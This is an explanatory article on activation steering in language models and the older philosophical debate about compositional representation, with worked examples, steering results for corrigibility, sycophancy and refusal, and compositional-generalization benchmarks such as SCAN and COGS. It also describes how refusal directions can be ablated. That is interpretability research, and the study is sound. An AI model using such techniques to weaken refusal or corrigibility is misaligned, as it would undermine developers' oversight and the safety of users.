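# Compositional representation in neural networks and the generalization of activation steering

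## What are compositional representation and activation steering?

Activation steering changes the behaviour of a neural network, usually a large language model, while it runs, without changing its trained weights. An engineer adds a vector, a list of numbers associated with a concept such as flattery or refusal, to the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. Compositional representation, an older subject from the philosophy of language and cognitive science, concerns complex representations made of parts that can recur in other combinations. Steering treats a concept as one of these parts, which an engineer can strengthen or weaken without changing the rest of the representation. How far anyone can rely on steering in untested cases depends on whether networks contain such parts.

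### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector at every token position, and that vector is called the activation at that layer and position.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how layers pass information to one another. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream, computes an output, and adds it back. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and whatever a layer adds persists until a later layer cancels it. Attention, one of the two components of a layer, moves information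 from one token's stream to another's. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Steering uses this arrangement. When an engineer adds a vector at layer 13, it joins the sum just as layer 13's own output does, and the later layers process both in the same way. The individual coordinates have no special meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, along with the weights that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior. That is one reason researchers look for concepts in directions rather than single coordinates. Although the stream is a plain sum, the layers that read it contain nonlinear steps, so the effect of two additions on the final text may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

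### Compositionality, systematicity and compositional generalization

The principle of compositionality holds that the meanings of an expression's parts and how they are combined determine the meaning of the whole (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Compositionality*, 2004). "Caesar conquered Gaul" and "Gaul conquered Caesar" have the same parts but different meanings because the parts are arranged differently.

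Systematicity and compositional generalization are related properties of speakers or machines, not of languages. A systematic speaker or machine that can represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John". Compositional generalization means handling new combinations of familiar parts correctly. For example, someone who has heard "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" understands "the dog is awake" the first time they hear it.

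Philosophers usually argue that these abilities are best explained by compositionality. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch". Language models raise a harder problem for the argument because they handle novel sentences. If they do so without compositional processing, then handling novel sentences does not require compositional structure. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had used systematicity to argue against neural networks as models of the mind in 1988, in the critique that opened the modern debate.

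The principle can extend beyond language, for instance to road signs, as long as the parts and the way they combine can be specified. For activations, the simplest proposal is that the parts are directions and that they combine by addition. But because addition ignores order, if a network represented "John loves Mary" only as the sum of a vector for each word, "Mary loves John" would have the same representation. To distinguish the two sentences, the representation must also encode who loves whom, a problem researchers call binding.

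### How to build a steering vector

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced a simple method of running the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and subtracting one activation from the other. A single pair gives a noisy result because the two prompts differ in more than the concept. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single pair with a dataset of pairs. This method, known as CAA, has become a standard reference point.

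Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answers. To build a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes from one's developers, one question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. One copy ends with the letter for "yes", the other with the letter for "no". The researchers run both copies through the model, record the residual stream at the answer letter, and subtract. Averaging over all pairs gives the difference-in-means vector:

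v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

While the model writes its reply, they add this vector to the residual stream at one layer, at every token position after the user's prompt:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, h' is the new one, and α is a multiplier that sets the steering strength. A negative α steers the model away from the behaviour.

Keeping the question constant within a pair is meant to cancel everything except the behaviour, but the answer letter still differs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) therefore describes randomizing which letter goes with the behaviour. Otherwise, the vector might encode little more than "answer A".

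In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer on held-out questions was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. Steering worked less well for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whatever the merits of their view. Both signs lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60 with α = 1 and to 0.56 with α = −1. Larger multipliers degraded the quality of the text, which limits how strongly the model can be steered.

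Two people who each build a "sycophancy vector" may well end up with different vectors, because the result also depends on which activations they use. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the intervention the same and varied only the text and token positions that supplied the activations. Across three models, average steering success was 0.476 when the activations came from the last token of a prompt that requested the behaviour, and 0.198 when they were averaged over answers that displayed it. Their explanation is that a good steering signal comes from the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour.

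### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had only three dimensions, and two contrast pairs for sycophancy gave these (invented) activations:

| | Sycophantic answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (7, 1, 2) | (4, 0, 1) | (3, 1, 1) |
| Pair 2 | (3, 3, 4) | (2, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 3) |
| Mean | (5, 2, 3) | (3, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 2) |

The steering vector is v = (2, 1, 2). On a new prompt the model computes h = (1, 3, 2). Steering with α = 1 gives h' = (3, 4, 4).

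A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained to detect a concept from activations, can measure the result. The tool goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The simplest version, which *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) calls a mass-mean probe, reuses the difference in means, v. It takes the dot product of the activation with v (multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products), then subtracts the value halfway between the dot products of the two class means. The mean sycophantic activation has a dot product of 18 with v and the other mean has 9, so the halfway value is 13.5. The new activation h scores 9 − 13.5 = −4.5, and the steered one scores 18 − 13.5 = 4.5. The logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.01 and 0.99. With α = 0.5, the score would be 0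 and the probability 0.5.

That flip follows from arithmetic, because the probe and the steering vector are the same v, so it is not evidence that the model would flatter anyone. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that probes detect correlations, not causes, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise urge caution about what to infer from the presence of information in a network. *The Geometry of Truth* shows that equally accurate probes can give directions with very different causal effects. One experiment used two probes for truth, both trained on statements about cities, that were about equally accurate at classifying statements about Spanish vocabulary. It added each probe's direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on the false Spanish statements and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that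 the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does real truths. The direction from logistic regression, the usual training method, scored 0.13, and the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77.

The toy example also shows how steering can cause side effects. A probe for another concept along (1, 0, −1) gives −1 both before and after steering, because that direction is perpendicular to v. But the output of a probe along (0, 1, 1), which might represent politeness, rises from 5 to 8 even though the steering was not meant to change politeness. This unintended change is called interference. Three dimensions allow only three mutually perpendicular directions. When a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, some of the concepts' directions must overlap.

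### Adding a vector and projecting one out

An engineer who wants less of a behaviour can add v with a negative α, or can delete the component of the activation that lies along v. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) gives the second operation, directional ablation, in compact form:

h' = h − r(rᵀh)

where r is v scaled to length 1 and rᵀh is the dot product of r and h. In the example, the steered activation (3, 4, 4) has the component (4, 2, 4) along v, and deleting it leaves (−1, 2, 0). The unsteered activation (1, 3, 2) has the component (2, 1, 2), and deleting that also leaves (−1, 2, 0).

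Addition moves every activation by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between them. A prompt that already provokes plenty of sycophancy gets the same shift as one that provokes none, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies as a major limitation of CAA. Ablation erases the differences along the direction, and its plain form has no adjustable strength. It can also overshoot, because non-sycophantic activations don't necessarily have a zero component along the direction. The probe gives the ablated activation (−1, 2, 0) a score of −13.5, far below the −4.5 of the average non-sycophantic example.

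Researchers use addition and ablation as complementary tests. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, treat successful addition as evidence that a direction is sufficient for a behaviour and successful ablation as evidence that it is necessary. In two small models, a single direction passed both tests for refusing harmful requests. When the refusals came from an instruction to decline everything, including harmless questions, even five directions together did not control them reliably, so refusal may not be a single part of the network.

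### Four things "steering generalizes" can mean

A developer might want an assistant to be more honest and less sycophantic, while still refusing exactly what it refused before. For this developer, a report that steering "generalizes" could mean any of four things. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) separates three of them in its criteria for methods of adapting models: generalization, composability and specificity.

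The vector may work on new inputs. A sycophancy vector from multiple-choice questions about politics is of little use unless it also works when a user shows the assistant a bad business plan. A vector that works in one format may not work in another. Panickssery and colleagues could steer refusal on multiple-choice questions, but in the 7-billion-parameter model, steering had essentially no effect on refusal in free-form answers, which was rated 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62 for α = −1, 0 and 1.

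A steering vector may work alongside other vectors. For example, a developer may want to add an honesty vector and subtract a sycophancy vector in the same run, using h' = h + α₁v₁ − α₂v₂, and get both effects at roughly the strength each had alone. The vectors can always be summed, but whether their effects on behaviour also add up is an empirical question. Ostermann and colleagues rate the evidence on composability as mixed for every family of steering methods they consider.

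Steering can also be judged by whether it leaves other behaviours alone. This matters even for a single vector, since subtracting sycophancy might also weaken refusal, which would be a more serious problem. Recent results suggest that Ostermann and colleagues were too generous in listing high specificity among the strengths of steering. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models on one behaviour at a time, scored the output on 67 behaviours, and found a statistically significant side effect in 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested. A vector can also keep its intended effect on new inputs but have larger side effects there. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, took interventions chosen for their performance on English prompts and tried them in four other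 languages, where the intended effect often survived but the side effects grew. Even if vectors have no side effects separately, they may have some when combined, because the downstream layers are nonlinear.

Finally, steering may affect only the intended object. If the assistant is summarizing a letter from a dishonest salesman, steering toward honesty should make the summary more accurate, including about his lies, without making the salesman himself honest. The same ambiguity affects refusal, since either the assistant or a character in a story it is writing may refuse, and sycophancy, since the flatterer may be the assistant or someone the user is asking about. CAA adds the same v at every position of the reply, and h + αv doesn't specify whose honesty should change.

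## What did Fodor and Pylyshyn argue, and how did connectionists reply?

In the mid-1980s, a group of psychologists and computer scientists called the connectionists revived the neural network as a theory of the mind. They trained networks of simple units that excite and inhibit one another on tasks such as forming the past tense of English verbs, and hoped to replace the symbols and rules of earlier cognitive science. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the replacement would fail. They argued that people who can think certain thoughts can always think certain others, and that a connectionist network does not explain why unless it is merely the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

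### Two machines that infer A from A&B

Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with connectionists that the mind contains representations, but disagreed about how those representations relate to one another. They illustrated the difference with two toy machines that infer "A" from "A and B". One is what they call a classical machine, meaning one that operates on structured symbols. Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape, it writes P. The other is a network with a node labelled "A&B" and a node labelled "A", wired so that exciting the first excites the second.

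Both machines give the right answer, but on the tape, the expression "A&B" contains a copy of "A" as a literal part, and one rule covers every expression of that form, including (A or B or C)&(D or E or F). In the network, the node labelled "A&B" has no parts. Its label is there for human readers, and swapping all the labels would not change how the network runs.

For Fodor and Pylyshyn, a representation has constituent structure when its parts are themselves representations and its content depends on the content of those parts and how they are arranged. In a classical machine, the operations on a representation also depend on this arrangement. Fodor and Pylyshyn mean "part" literally. The relation between a symbol and its parts must correspond to some physical relation in the brain, and the physical properties involved must cause the behaviour.

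Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim concerns only the level at which a system's states represent things. A VAX, a minicomputer of the time, processes symbols even though its circuits are networks of threshold elements. So the discovery that brains consist of neurons could not settle whether brains process symbols.

### The argument from systematicity

An older argument began from productivity. Speakers can in principle understand endlessly many sentences, and a finite creature can manage this only by building them from parts. Connectionists rejected the premise. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leaders of the movement, pointed out that people get lost in a sentence as short as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this a poor reply, since nobody has trouble with the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which piles up even more clauses. But they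 didn't need to win that dispute, because systematicity gave them the same conclusion without any appeal to infinity. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. It has an explanation if both thoughts consist of the same parts, put together by the same operations, and the parts mean the same in each.
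4. Connectionist networks have no such parts. One node or pattern stands for the first thought and another for the second, and nothing about the architecture makes them come together.
5. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of representations, though a network might implement the classical machine that it is.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first premise by contrasting knowing a language with owning a phrase book. A tourist could memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then thought must be systematic too. They extend the claim to animals, doubting that any animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but be unable to learn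 to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They offer no experiments for this claim about animals and say only that they would bet on it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue from inference. Anyone who infers "P" from "P and Q and R" also infers it from "P and Q". A classical machine handles both inferences with one rule, but a network could have the connection for one and lack it for the other. It could simplify premises with one, three or five conjuncts and fail on those with two, four or six. Its success could even depend on something irrelevant, such as the day it acquired the premise.

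Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a theory of mind has to name a mechanism that enforces systematicity. A connectionist could build every network so that whenever it has a node for "a loves b" it also has one for "b loves a", but they answer that this stipulates systematicity without explaining it. Training doesn't obviously supply the mechanism either. Connectionist learning, as they describe it, fits the connections to the statistics of experience, so a network whose experience had gaps could acquire the same gaps. In 1990, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued further that it is not enough to show that a connectionist mind could be systematic, because the theory must explain why systematicity holds as a law. By that standard, a network that passed every test of recombination would not meet the challenge if it passed only because its training data happened to be varied enough.

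Connectionists therefore faced a dilemma, which McLaughlin (2009) states in *Systematicity redux*. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of the mind's architecture. If it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought (a system of mental symbols with sentence-like structure), it is not an alternative to the classical theory.

Some philosophers argued that systematicity needs no explanation. One proposal was that it is true by definition, since nobody would credit a person with the thought that Mary loves John if that person could not think that John loves Mary. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, replies with the "pseudothought", a state just like a thought except that the person who has it lacks the systematically related states. Pseudothoughts do not count as thoughts under the definition, but the definition does not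 explain why people have so many real thoughts and no pseudothoughts.

Others appealed to evolution. Lormand grants that this might work for an insect with four innate thoughts, about warm food, cold food, warm water and cold water, but argues that human thoughts are too numerous, and vary too much from person to person, for evolution to have installed them pair by pair. Evolution might have installed an architecture that produces the pairs, but the explanation would still need to identify that architecture.

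### Smolensky's tensor products

Most connectionists attacked the fourth premise. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had been trying to give networks structured representations for years, so the two sides could not be divided over whether representations have structure. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn examine networks in which each concept has its own node, then claim with hardly any argument that the same conclusion holds when concepts are patterns spread over many units. If that were right, no network could have compositional representations, but all parties agree that a network implementing a Turing machine can have them.

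The comparison is a little unfair, because Fodor and Pylyshyn do say, in the pages Chalmers criticizes, that a network can have combinatorial structure by implementing a Turing machine. But they don't say which property of that network gives it this structure, or whether a network that implements nothing classical could have the same property. Lormand, who accepts their conclusion, agrees that they give almost no argument for extending their claim from single nodes to patterns.

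Fodor and Pylyshyn considered encoding roles with a unit for each combination of a person and a role, such as John-as-subject or Mary-as-object. This encoding can't distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally", because both switch on the same units. Finer units, such as one for being the person who loves Mary, would separate the two sentences, but the network would then need about as many units as the language has sentences. The units for John-as-subject and John-as-object would also be unrelated, so having the first would be no reason to expect the second.

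Paul Smolensky kept the idea of combining a person with a role but computed the combination from two vectors. He had presented the method in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987) before Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper appeared, and the full account is in Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. One vector, f, represents the filler (John) and another, r, represents the role (the one who loves). Their tensor product f ⊗ r is the grid of numbers made by multiplying every number in f by every number in r. A whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

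s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the agent role (1, 1) and the patient role (1, −1). The verb would need a role of its own, which this example omits to keep the arithmetic short. Each filler runs down the rows and each role across the columns, and "John loves Mary" comes out as follows:

```
John ⊗ agent  +  Mary ⊗ patient  =  John loves Mary
   1   1            3  −3              4  −2
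   2   2            1  −1              3   1
```

To find out who does the loving, take the dot product of each row of the sum with the agent role. The first row gives 4 − 2 = 2 and the second gives 3 + 1 = 4. The result, (2, 4), is John's vector multiplied by 2, the squared length of the role vector. The patient role gives (6, 2), which is twice Mary. Exchanging the two people gives a different grid:

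```
Mary ⊗ agent  +  John ⊗ patient  =  Mary loves John
   3   3            1  −1              4   2
   1   1            2  −2              3  −1
```

The left-hand columns of the two results are identical. Each is the sum of the vectors for John and Mary, (4, 3), which is all that a plain sum of word vectors would contain. The right-hand columns have opposite signs, and only they indicate who loves whom.

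Recovery is exact here because the two roles are perpendicular. Suppose the patient role were (1, 0) instead. "John loves Mary" would then have the rows (4, 1) and (3, 2), and reading it with the agent role would give (5, 5), or (2.5, 2.5) after division by 2. That is John plus half of Mary. Smolensky calls this leakage "intrusion", a case of the interference that arises whenever directions overlap. He proves that its size is the dot product of the two roles divided by the squared length of the role being read, which is 1/2 here. He also proves that leakage is avoidable as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. In this example, reading with (0, 1) instead of the agent role returns exactly John's vector, (1, 2). An m-dimensional space can hold at most m such roles, so some leakage is unavoidable with more than m.

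Flat bindings of this kind still face the objection about John, Mary, Bill and Sally. Smolensky notes that a network using roles for first and second position gets the same vector when it superposes the pairs ab and cd as when it superposes ad and cb. His method can avoid this by treating a whole clause as the filler of a further role, such as "first clause", but each added level makes the representation larger. With 100 numbers per filler and 10 per role, a simple binding takes 1,000 numbers, a clause bound to a further role takes 10,000, and another level takes 100,000.

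One operation binds any filler to any role, which is what matters for systematicity. A network that can form John ⊗ agent and Mary ⊗ patient this way needs nothing new to form Mary ⊗ agent and John ⊗ patient. Smolensky didn't regard the result as an implementation of a classical machine. He thought that the information in a network often has a useful symbolic description, but that the network processes it mostly by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel, not by applying rules step by step. He also thought that a network that merely implemented symbolic AI would be just as brittle.

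### Are the constituents really there?

Fodor and McLaughlin answered in 1990 that the constituents of a tensor product are not tokened, meaning that a physical instance of each one need not exist whenever an instance of the whole does. By contrast, a machine that writes "John loves Mary" on its tape also writes "John". In the worked example, the four units hold 4, −2, 3 and 1, and no group of them holds John's vector, (1, 2). A mathematician can derive that vector from the state, but they argued that it cannot cause anything in the network because it isn't present there, and so it cannot explain why the network behaves systematically.

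A related worry is that the same four numbers can be broken down in more than one way. They are also the sum of (4, 3) ⊗ (1, 0) and (−2, 1) ⊗ (0, 1), where neither filler stands for anyone, so the numbers alone don't determine that John and Mary are the real parts.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder replied to the first point by distinguishing two meanings of compositional representation. In concatenative compositionality, tokens of the parts appear in the token of the whole, as words appear in a written sentence. Functional compositionality requires only that there be reliable, general procedures for building the whole from the parts and for recovering the parts from the whole.

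Logicians have long used a scheme that is functional without being concatenative. It assigns each word a number, such as 3 for John, 1 for "loves" and 2 for Mary, and encodes a sentence by raising the first three primes to these powers, in word order, and multiplying the results. "John loves Mary" becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and "Mary loves John" becomes 2² × 3¹ × 5³ = 1,500. The sentence can be recovered by factoring, although the numeral 600 contains none of the numerals 3, 1 and 2. Tensor products are also functional without being concatenative. If functional compositionality is enough for systematic thought, a network can be compositional without being classical.

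Whether constituents can act as causes depends on the rest of the network. Suppose a later layer has weights that match the agent role, so that it receives John's vector when John is the agent and Mary's when Mary is. Its behaviour then depends on who the agent is, which seems to be all the causal influence a constituent needs. The weights also determine which way of splitting the sum is the real one, because they determine which one the later layers use. Fodor and McLaughlin could still insist that each constituent have a separate physical instance. But Fodor and Pylyshyn had used the example of the VAX computer to argue that a system's structure at one level need not resemble its structure at the level below, and it is hard to see why constituents should be an exception. Researchers can test whether a given trained network uses its supposed parts in this way by intervening on them.

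David Chalmers gave a working example in 1990. He used a recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), a network designed by Jordan Pollack that learns to compress the vectors for the parts of a phrase into a single vector and to recover them from it. Because the compressed vector is the same size as the vector for one part, it can serve as a part of a larger structure. Chalmers encoded active and passive sentences with a RAAM and trained a second network to turn the vector for an active sentence directly into the vector for its passive. The second network never extracts the subject, verb or object, as a classical program would have to do before rearranging them.

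A later paper, *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, reports that the second network got every remaining sentence right after training on only some of the transformations, when the RAAM had learned to encode all the sentences. When the RAAM itself was trained on only a random sample, it was much less successful at encoding and decoding new sentences. The paper attributes this weakness to the vectors chosen for the individual words, and reports 100 per cent generalization with a different choice.

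The perfect score on transformations counts heavily against Fodor and McLaughlin, since the network operated on structure without producing the separate tokens they required. But the encoding problem supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument. They wanted systematicity to follow from the architecture, and whether this network could represent new combinations depended on how a researcher had coded the words.

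Lormand argues that tensor products have ordinary syntactic parts, and that the best connectionist models are therefore a new kind of language of thought. Fodor and McLaughlin say tensor products have no constituents, while van Gelder says they have constituents in a non-classical sense. They all agree about the mathematics but disagree about what counts as a part, and whether tensor products escape the dilemma depends on how that is settled.

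### Do classical machines guarantee systematicity?

The third premise looks weaker on a second reading. Fodor and Pylyshyn suppose that English has a sentence pattern of noun phrase, transitive verb and noun phrase, and that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. It follows that "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" are both sentences. But this conclusion depends on the grammar, and a classical machine can run many grammars. One of them might divide nouns into a class that can only be subjects, which includes "John", and a class that can only be objects, which includes "girl". A machine running that grammar would still have symbols, constituents and structure-sensitive rules, but it could produce "John loves the girl" without being able to produce "the girl loves John".

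Fodor and Pylyshyn touch on this in a footnote citing Steven Pinker's evidence that children never go through a stage with separate kinds of noun phrase for subjects and objects. If a classical theory may use this fact about children to rule out the awkward grammars, a connectionist may use facts about learning or network design to rule out the awkward networks.

A classical theorist still needs fewer assumptions. They have to assume only that nouns form a single class, and thousands of pairs of thoughts follow, whereas a connectionist who has a separate node for each thought needs an assumption for every pair. Fodor and Pylyshyn make this point when they say that a classical theory would need a special rule to allow one sentence and exclude the other. The argument succeeds against networks of separate nodes but not against tensor products, which also need only one assumption, that the network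 applies the same binding operation to every filler and role. Neither the classical nor the tensor-product architecture makes systematicity a law without an added assumption, so the demand in its strictest form rules out both.

Even a weaker form of the demand was still hard to meet for networks that had to learn their structure. In 1994 Robert Hadley examined six connectionist models, including those of Smolensky, Chalmers and Pollack, and found no clear evidence that any of them could handle a word in a grammatical position where it had never appeared in training. The training sentences for some of the models probably included every word in every position. *On being systematically connectionist*, published the same year, listed half a dozen answers to the challenge and observed that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that any of them worked.

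### Does a part stay the same from one whole to the next?

Smolensky doubted that network representations would satisfy premise 3, which requires the shared parts to mean the same in both thoughts. This doubt bears more directly on steering than the rest of the exchange. In a passage that Fodor and Pylyshyn quote, he considers extracting a representation of coffee by subtracting "can without coffee" from "can with coffee". He expects a different result if a tree or a man replaces the can, with at best a family resemblance among the results.

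Fodor and Pylyshyn reply with the inference that turtles are slower than Ferraris, because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" has merely similar meanings in the two premises, the conclusion no longer follows, and nobody had said what kind of similarity would be enough to make the inference valid.

Smolensky's subtraction is almost the same as the one used to compute a difference-in-means steering vector. If he was right about coffee, such a vector partly reflects the contexts it came from. Chalmers (1993) goes further and argues that distributed networks can be compositional only because representations vary in this way. He says that if each concept had a fixed location in a network, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would have the same representation. Networks avoid this by representing a concept differently depending on its place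 in the structure, so no single pattern always and only stands for that concept. An engineer who wants a single vector for honesty would prefer that honesty had the same representation in every context.

The tensor product makes the difficulty exact. The dot product of two bindings is the dot product of their fillers times the dot product of their roles. The roles in the worked example are perpendicular, so anything bound to the agent role has a dot product of 0 with anything bound to the patient role, even when the filler is the same. The difference between Mary and John is (2, −1), so a linear probe built from agents would use (2, −1) ⊗ (1, 1). It gives 10 when Mary is the agent and 0 when John is, but 0 for both as patients. A probe built equally from agents and patients would use the average of the two roles, (1, 0), and it gives 5 for Mary and 0 for John in either position.

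Steering "John loves Mary" with the agents-only vector changes the agent from John to Mary and leaves the patient unchanged, which produces "Mary loves Mary". Adding the averaged vector instead moves the agent halfway from John to Mary, to (2, 1.5). It also moves the patient, which was already Mary, past the vector for Mary to (4, 0.5). In a network that bound concepts to roles in this way, a vector built from one role would not change the concept correctly in other roles, and a vector built from all the roles would change every character at once.

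## What would show that a network represents compositionally?

Nobody builds tensor products into a language model, so only experiments can show whether a trained model contains anything like reusable parts. Most experiments give a network new combinations of familiar words and measure only how many it gets right. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, object that this tests behavioural systematicity, while Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representational systematicity. A network has behavioural systematicity if it performs correctly on related inputs, such as "the octopus ate the fish" and "the fish ate the octopus". It has representational systematicity if its internal states for the two inputs share parts and its operations depend on how those parts are arranged.

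### How behaviour and representation come apart

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) describes a language with only four sentences, written in logical notation as aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries handles the whole language without error, so it would pass any behavioural test. But no part of the table stands for a, b or R, and deleting one entry would leave the other three intact.

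In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) discuss an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Ten names and ten predicates make 100 sentences. One speaker might have memorized 100 separate meanings while another knows the 20 words and a rule for combining them, and the two would agree about every sentence. To tell them apart, Evans proposed teaching both speakers the sentence Fz, which contains a new name, z, and seeing whether they understand Gz and Hz. The speaker who knows the rule would understand them, but the one who memorized meanings would not, having never learned those sentences. Machine learning researchers now test compositional generalization in much the same way.

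A network that has only memorized its training examples will fail this test, but one that uses a shortcut can still pass. Vegner and colleagues give an example from animal research, in which an animal sees two red shapes and has to choose between a pair of blue shapes and a pair of shapes in different colours. Psychologists took success as a sign that the animal understood the relation "same". Later experiments showed that some animals were responding to how much variety each set of items contained, which gives the right answer without reasoning about relations.

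Conversely, a network can encode the variables needed to solve a problem without using them. In a 2024 experiment that Vegner and colleagues describe, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on problems whose answers depended on recombinable hidden variables. They could decode those variables from its activations, but the model still failed on problems outside its training range. It succeeded only when they added a second network that took the decoded variables as its input.

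If a network solves a task by a shortcut, there may be no concept direction for a steering vector to strengthen. If it encodes a concept without using it, a probe will find a direction for that concept, but steering along it will not change the network's output.

### SCAN and the verb "jump"

The best-known behavioural test is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). It has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and a network must translate each into a sequence of actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. The networks of the time were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts that they did very badly when the test required longer action sequences than any in training, or when it used a verb that had appeared in training only on its own.

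In that last version, the training data contain "walk", "run" and "look" in every construction, but "jump" only as a one-word command. The test uses commands such as "jump twice". *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes networks' failure on this test to memorized biases that are present in the training set, where "jump" never combines with another word. Lake and Baroni concluded that even the best networks could not yet generalize systematically.

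Vegner and colleagues grade such tests on a scale that Hadley also proposed in 1994. Weak systematicity means handling familiar words in new combinations, provided each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. Strong systematicity means handling words in positions where they have never appeared. SCAN's random test probably requires only the weak kind. Even when 98 per cent of the data was held out of training, the test commands without "and" each appeared in training about eight times on average.

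The "jump" test is meant to test strong systematicity, but a good score is hard to interpret. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization, and Vegner and colleagues read the paper as showing that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on SCAN.

Low scores can also be misleading. In COGS, a later benchmark, models translate English sentences into logical formulas. Standard transformers were nearly perfect at using known words in new places but failed almost completely at new structures, such as deeper nesting of prepositional phrases. Part of this failure was due to the notation. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the same kind of model did significantly better after other researchers removed accidental patterns from the formulas without changing their meaning.

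*-CFQ* (2020) varied the training set size for a task of this kind and found that errors kept falling as the set grew, but compositional generalization remained difficult at every size.

### Meta-learning for compositionality

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard transformer and changed how they trained it. In meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), every training episode uses a different invented language. Its nonsense words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them, such as "repeat three times". The network receives study examples and a query as one input and must produce the right circles. Because the words change meaning between episodes, memorizing their meanings doesn't help. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network has to work out each new language from the examples alone.

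Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people, with 14 study examples and 10 queries, and they answered correctly 80.7 per cent of the time. The most systematic of the trained networks was right 82.4 per cent of the time when it sampled its answers, and always right when it gave its most probable answer. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating each word into exactly one circle. Lake and Baroni had put such mistakes into the training data at roughly the human rate, which weakens the resemblance as evidence. A variant of the method, trained without these added mistakes, had error rates below 1 per cent on SCAN and COGS tests of new words and word combinations. Lake and Baroni presented the work as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

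### What the critics tested

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, checked how new the test languages were. If we ignore which nonsense word names which operation, 179 of the 200 validation languages used a set of three operations that had already occurred together in training. The network might have stored these sets, in which case it only had to work out which word named which operation. They then ran every query ten times. On the three worst languages, the network was right 41, 52 and 54 per cent of the time. In the worst, it often treated the word for "repeat twice" as if it meant "repeat three times", although a study example ruled this out.

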